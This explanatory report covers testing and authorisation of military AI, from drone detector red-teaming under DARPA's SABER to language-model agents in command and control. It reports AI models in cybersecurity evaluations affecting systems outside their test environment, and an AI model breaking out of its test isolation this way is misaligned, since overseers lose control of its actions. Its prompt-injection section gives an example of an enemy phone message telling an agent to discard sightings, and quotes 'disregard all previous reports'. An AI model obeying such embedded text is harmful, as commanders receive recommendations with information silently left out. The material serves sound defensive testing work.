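Decoys are the best reply to the objection because they need no access and can be worth their price even if most of them fail. Suppose a plywood truck costs $200 and only one in a hundred draws a $50,000 munition. The enemy spends $20,000 on a hundred decoys, and the army wastes $50,000. This calculation doesn't show how often decoys fool a particular military detector. A test programme should probably begin with decoys, nets and ordinary break-ins, which many enemies could manage, and then devote less time to optimised patterns.

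### Cooperative and adversarial testing

US cyber testing has six phases, according to Bastian's presentation, and the last two are part of operational testing. In one of these, the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work openly with the people who built and run the system. They read the design documents, use accounts the programme gives them and look for as many weaknesses as they can. For the drone, they might find an old password on the ground station and an image-reading library with a known flaw.

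In the adversarial assessment, a team acts as the enemy while a real unit carries out its mission and tries to defend itself. The team needs only one route that stops the analyst from warning headquarters. The testers record whether the unit noticed the attack, how long that took and whether it could still do its job. The cooperative search comes first so that the programme can repair the obvious faults. Otherwise an expensive team may spend its week exploiting the old password, and nobody learns how the unit would cope with a more capable enemy.

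An AI red team adds people who can design patterns, deceive sensors and predict how a model will respond. It can therefore find attacks that an ordinary cyber team would probably not think of, such as hanging a net on a truck. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian complains that security work has been "overly focused on the model" and neglects the surrounding sensors, data links and environment. An AI red team can target the model and its surroundings in one attack. For example, it might copy the detector from a maintenance laptop, use the copy to design a net, cover the trucks with it and jam the second sensor that would have seen through it.

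### GARD and SABER

DARPA launched an earlier programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against specific, known attacks (DARPA, 2019). GARD produced a testbed called Armory, where researchers could test their defences against known attacks and change the scenario. Armory used the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that covers evasion, poisoning, extraction and attempts to infer the training data (DARPA, 2021).

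DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA gave some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office and planned to end GARD in fiscal 2024. Testers can easily repeat known attacks with the tools, but can't use them to show that a defence will stop a new one. The National Academies found in 2023 that defences built against known attacks did not stop new ones.

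SABER, the successor in this area, studies attacks on complete systems and does not develop defences. Bastian's plan has two nine-month exercises, one with a self-driving ground vehicle and one with a drone, each with four experiments. It scores the red team with

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack on a common scale, and the three weights *θ* add up to one. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 to 8 kilometres per hour, *P* is 0.4. If *T* is 0.5, *C* is 0.3 and the weights are equal, the weighted sum is also 0.4, so *R* is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

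The fourth experiment aims to raise *R* by 40%, which here means 3.5. The team could reach this goal by cutting *T* and *C* from a total of 0.8 to 0.46, with the vehicle still driving at 8 kilometres per hour. Lowering *T* and *C* does make the attack more dangerous, but a commander would want to see the three numbers separately. The drone exercise has a further problem because its two listed measures are the mission success and failure rates, and dividing failures by successes would make *R* fall as the attack improved. Comparing success rates with and without the attack would fix this.

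Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports that BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026. The software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May. Neither announcement gives test results, and outsiders may see few of them because DARPA requires a secret clearance for the exercises and a government review before any publication (*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, 2025).

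### Detection under attack

For the army's own drone, the most useful number is the share of vehicles that the detector finds when the enemy uses a pattern. Let *D* be the normal detection rate, *s* the share of otherwise successful detections that the pattern defeats and *q* the share of vehicles that carry it. Then

detection under attack = *D* × (1 − *sq*)

If the pattern defeats 60% of otherwise successful detections and 30% of vehicles carry it, the detection rate falls from 95% to 95% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.3), or about 78%. If every vehicle carries it, the rate falls to 38%. The table shows the results for the usual mission with 20 vehicles and about 20 false alarms.

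| Vehicles with the pattern | Detection rate | Vehicles found | Marks on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 19.0 | 39 |
| 30% | 78% | 15.6 | 35 |
| All | 38% | 7.6 | 27 |

The analyst is unlikely to notice the difference between 39 marks and 35, since false alarms alone often vary by four or five between missions. The 78% can also be misleading, because if the six vehicles with the pattern are the enemy's missile launchers, the detector finds only 38% of them.

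To estimate *s*, testers can fly past each truck twice in similar conditions, once with the pattern and once without, and count only the pairs in which the detector found the bare truck. If the pattern prevents detection in 24 of 40 such pairs, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 75%. With the pattern on every vehicle, detection could therefore be anywhere from about 24% to 54%. If the testers chose this pattern because it did best in earlier flights, they need new flights to measure it.

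A second sensor can recover much of the loss. Suppose a thermal camera finds 80% of vehicles, is unaffected by the pattern, and has misses unrelated to the detector's. When every vehicle carries the pattern, the detector misses 62% of them and the camera misses 20% of those, so together they miss about 12% and find 88%. The thermal camera will add its own false alarms. The enemy may also cover vehicles to hide their heat, which is why DARPA expects SABER's red team to consider several sensors at once.

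### A test plan

A test plan should state the attacker's goals as mission failures. For the drone, one goal might be to move six missile launchers past the camera without any being marked, and another might be to produce so many false marks that the analyst stops checking them. A team told only to "find vulnerabilities" may spend its time on a flaw that doesn't affect the mission.

The plan should also specify how much the team knows about the model. DARPA's FAQ lists four levels of access for SABER. White-box access usually means that the team knows everything about the model, and gray-box access usually means that it knows part, such as which public model the developers started from. With black-box access, the team can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and with hidden-box access it can't do even that. Pursuing the same goal at several levels shows how much secrecy helps the defender.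 In the car-park experiment, giving the attacker full knowledge of the retrained detector lowered the detector's confidence only from 0.55 to 0.43. If the drone's results were similar, guarding the model file more closely would do little to prevent attacks that use painted roofs, although it would still help stop someone from replacing the file.

The budget matters because a search that finds nothing may have been too short. Suppose one pattern in 100 defeats the detector. A team that tries 20 at random has an 18% chance of finding one that works, while an enemy who tries 300 has a 95% chance. The team should search on a computer, where each attempt costs almost nothing, and save the flights for the most promising patterns. A reasonable budget for the drone might be four people for 20 working days, one powerful computer, $50,000 in materials and 60 flights. SABER's events last at least seven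 days, and DARPA measures how much computing the red team uses.

The main measures are the detection rate with and without the attack, the number of false detections, the resources the attack requires and the time until somebody notices it. Testers should also record what the analyst decides, because a detector whose failure is obvious may do less harm than one that directs the analyst to the wrong location. The National Academies found that the effect of attacks on people working with AI was poorly understood.

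The team and the programme should agree on a stopping rule before they start. For example, the test could end when the team has hidden the launchers on five flights out of ten, or when it has used up its allotted time. If time runs out first, the team should report "not achieved in 20 days by four people with gray-box access", so that readers can compare this effort with a real enemy's resources. Calling the system "secure" would overstate the result. If the team succeeds early, it may be worth using the remaining days to pursue a second goal.

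A repaired system needs to be tested against new attacks as well as the old one. Suppose the developer retrains the detector on pictures of the net, and the same net now defeats 10% of otherwise successful detections instead of 60%. With the net on every vehicle, detection rises from 38% to about 86%. The red team then designs a new net against the repaired detector, and this one defeats 45%. Detection with the new net is 52%, which is the realistic figure and is well below the 80% the programme might require against covered vehicles.

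Testers need several attacks because a single one can make a defence look better than it is. Wang and colleagues tested a defence that blacks out the background of training images and pastes random patterns onto the cars. On the street images, their original attack with full knowledge left the defended detector's average confidence at 0.62, but starting the search from a random pattern brought it down to 0.48.

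Retests also have to include ordinary conditions. The defence reduced confidence on clean street images only from 0.96 to 0.92. But with motion blur and no pattern on the car, the defended detector's confidence averaged 0.65, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary retrained detector. A drone programme could therefore fix a weakness that an enemy might exploit and create a larger one that appears whenever the drone turns quickly.

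### How long a result lasts

A red-team result shows what a particular team could do with the tools it had at the time. Suppose a team needs 40 working days to break into the drone's ground station, and better software, including AI models that search code for flaws, halves that time every six months. After two years, the same break-in takes two and a half days. An army that relied on catching intruders within a month would no longer catch them in time, even though the ground station had not changed.

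Attacks on models may become easier too. DARPA's *GARD* page describes attacks that need progressively less knowledge of their target, and the National Academies expected such attacks to develop as quickly as network attacks did in the early 2000s. Bastian's presentation places conventional cyber attacks that use AI outside SABER's scope, so a programme also needs its ordinary cyber team to test with current AI tools.

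Every test result should include the test date, the tools used and, for the official who accepts the remaining risk, an expiry date. The programme can automatically rerun stored attacks on each new model version with little effort. A full exercise is worth repeating when an enemy captures a drone, when someone publishes a much better attack tool, or after a year if neither happens.

An army can also slow the enemy's preparations by keeping a model hidden. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably ones that stay unused until a war begins. The enemy could not recover such a model from a crashed drone or study its reactions beforehand. But the army would also have no record of how the model performs in service, and would be relying on test flights when it most needs the detector to work.

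## Testing language models and agents

A drone's detector does one job, and testers can count how many objects it marks correctly. A language model can be given many different tasks. An officer might ask it which road the enemy will take, then have it draft a fuel request. Each answer is a page of text, and testers can't list every acceptable answer in advance. If the model can also search databases and send messages, testers have to judge those actions as well as the text.

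### How an agent works

A language model takes a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats until the answer is complete. The user and the surrounding software specify the task in the text they supply, called the prompt.

An agent runs such a model in a loop. Suppose a brigade headquarters has one that proposes where units should move (another invented example):

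1. An officer types an objective, such as keeping the northern road open until Friday.
2. The model outputs a request to search the latest patrol reports.
3. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the prompt.
4. The model outputs another request, perhaps for fuel stocks, and the loop continues until it produces a recommendation.
5. The software saves notes from the session and adds them to the prompt next time.

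Nobody fixed this sequence of searches beforehand, and a different patrol report in step 3 could have led to different searches. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, call such a sequence a trajectory. They distinguish the model from the agent, which adds memory, tools and the control loop, and from the deployed system, which adds other agents, the operators and their organisation. A good test result for the model alone is fairly weak evidence that the agent or the deployed system will perform well.

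### What the US military uses

The most prominent system is Maven Smart System, a government-owned platform that the software company Palantir develops. It grew out of the Maven computer-vision programme. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a user can select a target that a vision model has marked, compare nearby strike options by distance, fuel and time, and order the strike on the same screen.

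Use of Maven is growing quickly. Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May that it had over 50,000 users (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). By September it had more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). In October a new licence opened it to every Marine Corps command, and it processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). Stanley says it has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (quoted in Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). A fault in Maven can therefore disrupt work that several separate systems used to handle.

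A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. The command generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Public accounts don't make clear how much of this Claude did and how much vision models and analysts did. In May, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, DoD increased the number of suppliers authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Testing Maven with Claude would not show how Maven performs with another company's model.

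For general work, DoD has a portal called GenAI.mil. According to Stanley's statement, it has over 1.2 million users and more than 60,000 agents. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* reports that the portal, which already had Google's Gemini, recently added models from OpenAI and xAI. Units also build their own tools. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relies on a single interview by another outlet, reports that specialists at US Transportation Command had to produce a first working version within 24 hours, which would leave time for very little of the testing described for the drone.

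On 25 June 2026 DoD announced Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets, and promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the first uses will be in military decision-making and predictive targeting. Agent Network is one of seven priority projects that were due for initial demonstrations by July. War on the Rocks reports that DoD missed the deadline and has not commented on the projects' status, so it is unclear whether units rely on Agent Network yet.

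The official figures mostly measure speed and volume. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with enabling strikes on more than 13,000 targets, and concludes that "the question now is not whether it works". But his statement gives no error rate, and the number of strikes doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

### The eight assumptions

Richard and colleagues examined whether existing test methods can support promises like the one made for Agent Network. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from US, British and NATO organisations, extracted 240 test practices, and held a dozen interviews with people who work in testing, acquisition, AI evaluation and policy. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test behind these practices, and sorted them into four groups.

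| Group | What established tests assume |
|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample them; they know the inputs in advance; the set of connected tools and systems is fixed |
| Stability | Repeated trials measure the same process; results stay valid until someone declares a change; the objective stays the same |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole |
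| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the time and authority to stop it |

Agents weaken all eight. In an assurance case, the claim may be clear and the test result correct, but the argument connecting them no longer holds. The study illustrates this with hypothetical command-and-control scenarios. The four cases below are based on those scenarios and use invented figures.

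Testers can't think of every case in which an agent might fail, because it can combine any units and tools it has access to. Suppose an agent recommends reassigning units as a battle develops. One recommendation moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and another removes the unit that is screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Because both are reassignments, testers may put them in the same class and check a random sample. If one recommendation in 200 is of the dangerous kind, a sample of 45 will contain none about 80% of the time. The agent can pass all 45, which is good evidence about typical reassignments but no evidence that it won't expose the attack. Testers can add this case to their tests, but only once somebody has thought of it.

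**Stability.** An agent's test results can stop applying as its memory builds up during deployment. In a hypothetical case, an agent on a warship maintains the picture of nearby vessels from one watch to the next. It did well in tests where each trial started with an empty memory. Three weeks into a deployment, its memory mixes real sightings with its own inferences, with no labels to distinguish them, so one night's guess that a radar contact is a fishing boat reaches the next officer as a fact. Nothing prompts a retest, because the model file still matches its signature and nobody has declared a change. Clearing the memory at every change of watch would make the test results apply again, but the navy wanted the agent because it carries information over.

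**Composability.** Subagents that pass tests separately can still fail together. Suppose a planning agent divides its work among subagents for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, and testers check each one separately and find its plans sound. The strike plan could still start at dawn while the supply plan delivers the ammunition at noon. Staff officers would probably have noticed the conflict while coordinating the plans, but now the agent coordinates them. Richard and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment with two language models that each complied with an attacker less than 3% of the time. By combining them, the attacker got unsafe outputs 43% of the time. The experiment shows that combining two safe models can produce an unsafe system, but the 43% doesn't estimate how often a planning system would fail, because the attack was deliberate.

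**Supervisability.** Suppose an officer must approve every reassignment an agent recommends. In a quiet exercise, the agent makes 20 recommendations an hour, and the officer rejects 90% of the bad ones that testers plant. During an attack, it makes 120 an hour, which cuts the time for each from three minutes to 30 seconds. Testers can't tell from the exercise how many bad recommendations the officer would catch at that rate. Nor can they tell from the approval rate in service, which rises both when the recommendations improve and when the officer stops reading them. Testers should plant bad recommendations at the pace expected in battle and record the officer's reasons for rejecting them.

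The study has important limits. Classified programmes may already deal with these problems, and public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do. The researchers drew their interviewees from personal contacts. Above all, Richard and colleagues ran no tests and inferred the weaknesses from how agents work. Many of the remedies they discuss come from preprints and remain unvalidated in command and control. They also leave methods for testing supervisability largely to future research. The study offers good questions to ask about a test report, but it doesn't show that any particular military system is unsafe.

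### Prompt injection

A language model receives both instructions and data as text, whereas ordinary software can keep the two separate. A sentence in a document that an agent retrieves can therefore work as a command, a problem that security researchers call prompt injection.

Suppose the enemy leaves a phone for a patrol to find. One of its messages is written as a note to analysts, with an instruction to treat all sightings on the northern road as duplicates. The brigade's AI agent searches the phone's contents and ignores those sightings in its next recommendation. The enemy didn't need a password to do this. Checking the format of incoming text wouldn't catch the message, because its format is normal. The instruction can also affect later sessions if the agent saves it in memory, and one agent can pass it on to another.

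Prompt injection is both a security and a reliability fault, because an adversary can use it to change what the system does, and ordinary text can have the same effect by accident. For example, a search may return an old exercise message that reads "disregard all previous reports" and cause the agent to leave out this morning's reports. Even if only one page in a million contained such a phrase, a system that processed 6 million pages a day would process about six of them daily. In both cases, the officer sees a plausible recommendation that omits information.

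Testers can plant instructions in documents, some hostile and some innocent, and compare the agent's actions with and without them over many runs. A low success rate for the hostile instructions is only limited reassurance, since an attacker can keep rewording the message until it works. Tests therefore also need to cover what happens when an attack succeeds. An officer may still catch the error if the agent can only draft text, but if it can send orders, a unit may move before an officer has checked them. Removing the agent's ability to send orders is probably more dependable than training the model to ignore hostile text.

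### Run-to-run variation

Showing the detector the same image 45 times counts as one trial, but an agent may act differently each time it gets the same task. The software that runs a language model usually picks tokens partly at random, and Richard and colleagues cite studies in which outputs varied even with settings that users expected to keep them the same. One different word early in a trajectory can lead to a different search and then a different recommendation.

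Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step independently has a 98% chance of being correct and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it has a 67% chance of completing 20 steps correctly and a 36% chance of completing 50. Real agents sometimes correct their mistakes, and sometimes one mistake causes several more, so measuring complete trajectories is better than multiplying the success rates of single steps.

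Testers need many different tasks as well as many runs of each. Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks ten times each and succeeds in 80 of the 100 runs. It may succeed eight times in ten on every task, in which case running it several times and comparing the answers could help. Or it may always succeed on eight tasks and always fail on the other two, in which case rerunning it would only repeat the failures. Testers should report the results for each task, because the average is 80% in both cases.

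Variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether a new version is better. If the old version succeeds in 40 of 50 runs and the new one in 43, the difference is six percentage points, but its standard error is about seven and a half, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating several agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs.

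### False statements and silent changes

Language models often produce fluent statements that are false. War on the Rocks cites the HalluLens benchmark, on which leading models gave false answers to roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. When asked about things that don't exist, they invented answers up to 94% of the time. These figures are second-hand and come from a benchmark designed to draw out false answers. Newer models may do better, and the figures may not apply to agents that look up documents instead of answering from memory. Because the rates vary so widely, a programme has to measure the rate on its own task.

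Testers could ask the brigade's agent about a battalion that doesn't exist and count how often it reports that it has no record. They should also check a sample of the agent's statements against the documents it cites, because it may cite a real document that doesn't support the statement. Even if only 1% of statements are false, a summary with 40 statements has about a one-in-three chance of containing at least one false one.

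The drone programme can use the fingerprint to check that it has the model it tested. But if a language model runs on a supplier's servers, the army may have only a name to identify it by. The supplier could change the model, its filters or its built-in instructions without changing the name. Public reports about Maven and GenAI.mil don't describe such a change, but users might not notice one, because they would see only that some answers were different, and answers vary from run to run anyway.

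The contract should fix the version of each component, require notice of any change and give the programme time to repeat its tests. That time may be short, since DoD's January strategy requires adopting leading models within 30 days of their release.

### Claims that tests can support

No practical test can show that an agent "gives sound advice" in general. Richard and colleagues argue that tests could support narrower claims, provided the methods mature.

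The programme can begin by limiting the agent's mission. For example, the agent might propose movements for one brigade over the next 12 hours, using five named databases. It would have no ability to send orders, and the software would clear its memory daily. These limits form the agent's operating envelope. Testers can draw scenarios from the envelope, and adding a sixth database would call for a retest.

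Fewer databases also mean fewer secrets to protect. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* gives a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. An AI system combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to work out which units will soon have readiness problems, although no single document contains that assessment.

Testers should also score the agent's whole trajectory, including its choice of tools, the inputs it gives them, the order of its steps and any effects that can't be undone. An agent may recommend the right road after relying on a week-old report or trying to open a file it had no permission to use. A score for the final answer alone would count both cases as successes.

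Reading hundreds of logs takes a long time, so developers sometimes use another language model as a judge. Studies cited by Richard and colleagues found that no judge did well on every type of task, and that rewording the scoring instructions changed the verdicts. Altering an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions increased false-positive rates by up to 90%. Model judges are useful for finding logs that a person should read, but they should not decide whether a system passes.

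Engineers can enforce some rules without relying on the model. A program placed between the model and its tools can check each requested action and block those that break a rule. It could block any proposal to move a screening unit within two hours of an attack unless a named officer has approved it. Putting the same rule in the prompt only makes the model more likely to follow it. Engineers can test the program like any other software, and may be able to prove that it applies the rule correctly. The program still needs accurate records of which units are screening and when the attack starts. A rule such as "respect the commander's intent" is too vague to enforce this way.

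To test behaviour that no rule covers, testers need to run the system repeatedly from a recorded starting state, including the contents of its memory. Suppose they draw 60 scenarios at random from the mission description and run each five times without a failure. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 runs provide as much evidence as 300/(1 + 4 × 0.5) = 100 independent runs. This supports a success rate of at least about 98% at 90% confidence. Testers can then repeat the runs with memory built up over a full day, changing one item in it at a time to see which items affect the recommendation. If the system has several agents, they can also plant an error in one agent's output and record how far it spreads.

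### A common evaluation harness

Repeating this work for every model and programme would be expensive. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for DoD, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for a common "evaluation harness", software that gives a system its test tasks, records what it does and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) reports that the project, called MYSTIC DEPOT, also covers benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top-secret work. The harness must simulate poor network connections, run automated attacks with hostile prompts and work on computers cut off from other networks. Companies had about two weeks to respond, and DIU does not appear to have announced an award.

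DIU also wants to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone, Peck reported in Military Times, and the harness should let experts assess workload and mission performance in all three cases. This may be the most valuable part of the call, because it would produce evidence about how well people can supervise AI, where the documented methods are weakest. The benchmarks must also include performance baselines from open models, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, which would give testers a common reference for comparing suppliers.

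A shared harness would make it much easier to rerun hundreds of tasks when a supplier releases a new model. DoD currently depends on vendors' benchmarks, according to War on the Rocks, and a shared harness would reduce that dependence. But a score on a shared benchmark measures how a model performs with the harness's tools and starting memory, so the brigade would still have to test its agent with its own databases and officers. Suppliers may also tune their models to the benchmark, which is why the call includes a request for "gaming resistance".

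### Isolating the test

An agent can do damage during a test if its tools connect to real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious failures in their own cybersecurity evaluations, in which the tested models had affected systems outside the test environment. Richard and colleagues cite the disclosures as a sign that evaluating advanced models remains an unsolved problem even for their developers. The incidents are also strong evidence that testers should verify isolation before they start, rather than rely on a network diagram.

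A gap in the isolation could let a practice order from the brigade's agent reach a real unit. Engineers should test the isolation by using every tool the agent will have to try to contact an outside address or log in to a live system. The network should allow only a short list of connections, and the test accounts should have passwords that work nowhere else. A separate computer that the agent can't reach should record the traffic and be able to cut the connection. These measures are needed even if the agent's prompt tells it to stay inside the test environment. Disconnecting the environment from the internet is not enough if it still has a link to live military systems.

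Isolation also protects the test results, because an agent with outside access might find the answers instead of working them out. But a closed environment lacks the live data the agent will use in service. Testers can replay recorded data, but the recording won't contain responses to queries that nobody made at the time. After the agent has passed in the closed environment, testers could let it read copies of live data through a one-way inbound connection.

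## Authorising a system and setting limits on its use

Even after a detector or an agent receives a good test report, somebody has to weigh that report against military need, cost and schedule and decide whether to put the system into service. Richard and colleagues call this decision the determination to field and note that it typically rests with an authority outside the test organisation. In the United States, several officials share the decision, and each examines only part of the drone.

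### The route to an ATO

An ATO covers everything inside a boundary. For the drone, the boundary might include the onboard computer, the radio link and the ground station with the analyst's screen. If the marks also go to the artillery network, which lies outside the boundary, the Department of Defense requires a written agreement on how the two systems interact. The agreement also makes network defenders less likely to mistake the AI system's traffic for an intruder's.

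The infrastructure layer needs the ATO. The model gets a separate review called Assess Only, which the department uses for technology below the level of a complete system. The two reviews come together as follows:

1. The cybersecurity team selects security controls for the infrastructure layer, installs them and checks that they work.
2. Meanwhile, the developers assemble evidence on the model, including its bill of materials, test results and record of changes.
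3. The team adds this evidence to the infrastructure layer's authorisation package.
4. A security control assessor reviews the package and sends it to the authorising official, who makes the final decision.

The department has no fixed standard for how much evidence on a model is enough to authorise it, so the developers should agree with the authorising official beforehand on what each check must show.

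Unresolved faults go into a plan of action and milestones, which lists the remaining repairs and their deadlines. Suppose a scan finds a critical flaw in the drone's image-reading library, and the supplier needs 60 days to repair it. The authorising official can refuse the ATO, or accept the flaw for 60 days and record the reasons in the plan. An official who accepts the flaw might require the ground station to stay off all other networks until the repair arrives.

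The department also requires an ATO with conditions for systems that skipped steps in the process or lack adequate evidence. An ATO with conditions can therefore mean either that one well-understood flaw remains or that nobody has properly examined part of the system, so a commander should read the conditions before relying on the approval.

Adding a model to a system that already has an ATO typically doesn't require a new one, although the authorising official can demand it. This is reasonable for security, since a retrained detector usually gives an intruder no new way into the network. But a drone's ATO could remain valid even if its new detector found only 80% of vehicles. The programme therefore needs a separate performance approval for each version of the model.

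### Who accepts the risk of a missed truck

Since the authorising official isn't responsible for model performance, someone else has to accept that risk. US acquisition rules already assign that responsibility for hazards that could injure people or damage equipment. The programme manager can accept low and medium risks, a programme executive officer must accept serious ones, and the service's acquisition executive must accept high ones.

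It is less clear whether these rules cover a detector that misses a truck, because the detector itself injures nobody. The harm comes later, when a unit that received no warning meets the column. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, broaden the definition of harm to include damage to mission outcomes, which would cover the missed truck. Most of them work in DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office, but their framework is a proposal, and it leaves each organisation to assign roles and decide how much risk is acceptable.

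For the drone, the programme manager could certify that the detector met its requirement, and the general whose units will rely on it could sign a statement accepting the risk from the trucks it still misses. The general can judge better than a security official whether missing one truck in 20 is tolerable, because she knows what other sources would warn her troops. If nobody has to sign, each official can assume that another has accepted the risk.

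### The risk management construct of September 2025

The Department of War announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its older framework, which it criticised for static checklists and manual work. The new construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. The main change is to monitor a system automatically instead of assessing it at one point in time, with the aim of keeping its authorisation up to date.

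Systems reach initial operating capability in the build phase, while comprehensive testing comes later, in the test phase, before full operating capability. The first units could therefore be flying the drone before testing is complete. That may be acceptable if the early approval is narrow, for example if it covers only daylight flights by one unit with no connection to weapons.

The construct also encourages programmes to reuse assessments across systems. If the navy wants the army's drone, it can probably reuse much of the evidence on the ground station, but not the 95% detection rate, because nobody has tested the detector over water. Under the Tailoring Guide, officials who reuse an assessment must check that the evidence suits the new use.

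The announcement doesn't mention AI. The Tailoring Guide, which DoD wrote for the older framework, is still in use because the September 2026 software instruction relies on it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, that instruction also requires software teams to record which AI models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test software. A similar record for the detector would show the authorising official whether the model had changed since the last approval.

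### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, rather than an authorisation to operate (ATO), governs whether a weapon may choose its own targets. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that senior officials must review such weapons before development and again before fielding, with some exemptions.

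The drone that only shows marks to an analyst is not a weapon. If the marks guide an armed drone whose operator selects every target, the armed drone counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review, provided it has no autonomous mode. CSIS argues that the definition needs updating because the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now part of the weapon. This argument is persuasive because a programme could have a detector find targets, an agent rank them and an operator click "approve", and treat none of the three as an autonomous weapon.

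The current version of the directive appears to be the one dated 25 January 2023, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) described in March as the most recent. The presidential memorandum of 5 June required an update by 3 September. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and DoD does not appear to have announced it since. A programme should check the department's directives website before relying on the 2023 text.

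In a letter of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026) asked what the department would do to reduce the risks if the new version of its autonomous weapons directive speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits human judgement. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow operators to end an engagement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strictly the reviews have enforced those limits.

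### From test results to limits

A limit on use should follow from what testers found, or from what they didn't test. The table gives invented results for the drone.

| Test result | Limit on use | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight, open country, no snow: found 76 of 77 vehicles | Analysts may use marks to choose which vehicles to report | Authority to act |
| Night: found 28 of 40 | Marks may prompt a closer look, but analysts may not report a road as empty | Time |
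| Towns: no tests | No marks within two kilometres of a town | Place |
| Missile launchers: found 9 of 9 | Nobody may declare an area free of launchers from the screen alone | Target type |
| Radio jamming: no tests | The ground station hides the marks and warns the analyst | Connectivity |
| Military ambulances: marked 6 of 6 as military vehicles | No marks may go to weapons | Authority to act |
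| All flights took place in June and July | Approval ends on 31 October or at the first snow | Duration |

If the trials were independent, the daytime result barely supports the 95% claim at 90% confidence. The nine launchers support a claim of only 77% at the same confidence, even though none was missed. The jamming row gives no evidence of how well the detector works under jamming. The approval should mark that condition as "untested", because people may otherwise assume the daytime figure applies.

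The detector is still useful at night if analysts treat a blank screen as weaker evidence that no truck is there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a truck is on a certain road. If the screen stays blank, the chance falls to about 5% by day but only to 23% at night, when the detector misses three trucks in ten. A mark on the screen at night is still a reason to look, so banning night flights would waste some of the drone's value.

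### Orders, operators and software

A commander can issue an order within an hour, and it can cover things that no sensor measures, such as "do not use the marks near the refugee camp". But people have to receive the order, remember it and recognise when it applies. If crews fly 300 missions a month and overlook a rule on night use in one of every 50, they would break it six times a month.

Operators can notice conditions that nobody anticipated. An analyst who sees fresh snow in the video can stop relying on the marks before headquarters issues an order. She is less likely to notice a gradual change, such as dirt building up on the lens, or to remember seven limits while a unit is asking for help. The ground station can display the limits that currently apply so that she does not have to rely on memory.

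Software applies a limit the same way every time, but a mistake in the code or its settings can affect every mission. If the programme sets the clock to the wrong time zone, the night rule will apply at the wrong hours on all 300 missions. To enforce a limit, software also needs something it can measure, such as the time, the drone's position or the strength of the radio signal, and an attacker may be able to falsify that measurement.

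The drone programme would do best to enforce the limits on use at night, in towns and under jamming in software, and use orders for the rest. Commanders may need to lift a limit in an emergency, for example to see any marks at all during a night attack. The system should let a named officer do this for a set time, keep a warning on the screen and record the decision. The ban on sending marks to weapons, by contrast, cannot be lifted in a hurry if there is no connection to the artillery network.

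### Runtime assurance

Some limits must be enforced faster than a person can react. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches a complex component and switches control to a simpler, verified one when the system is about to cross a boundary. Engineers then have to show that the monitor switches in time and that the simpler component can keep the system safe from that point on, but they don't have to prove that the complex component always behaves well.

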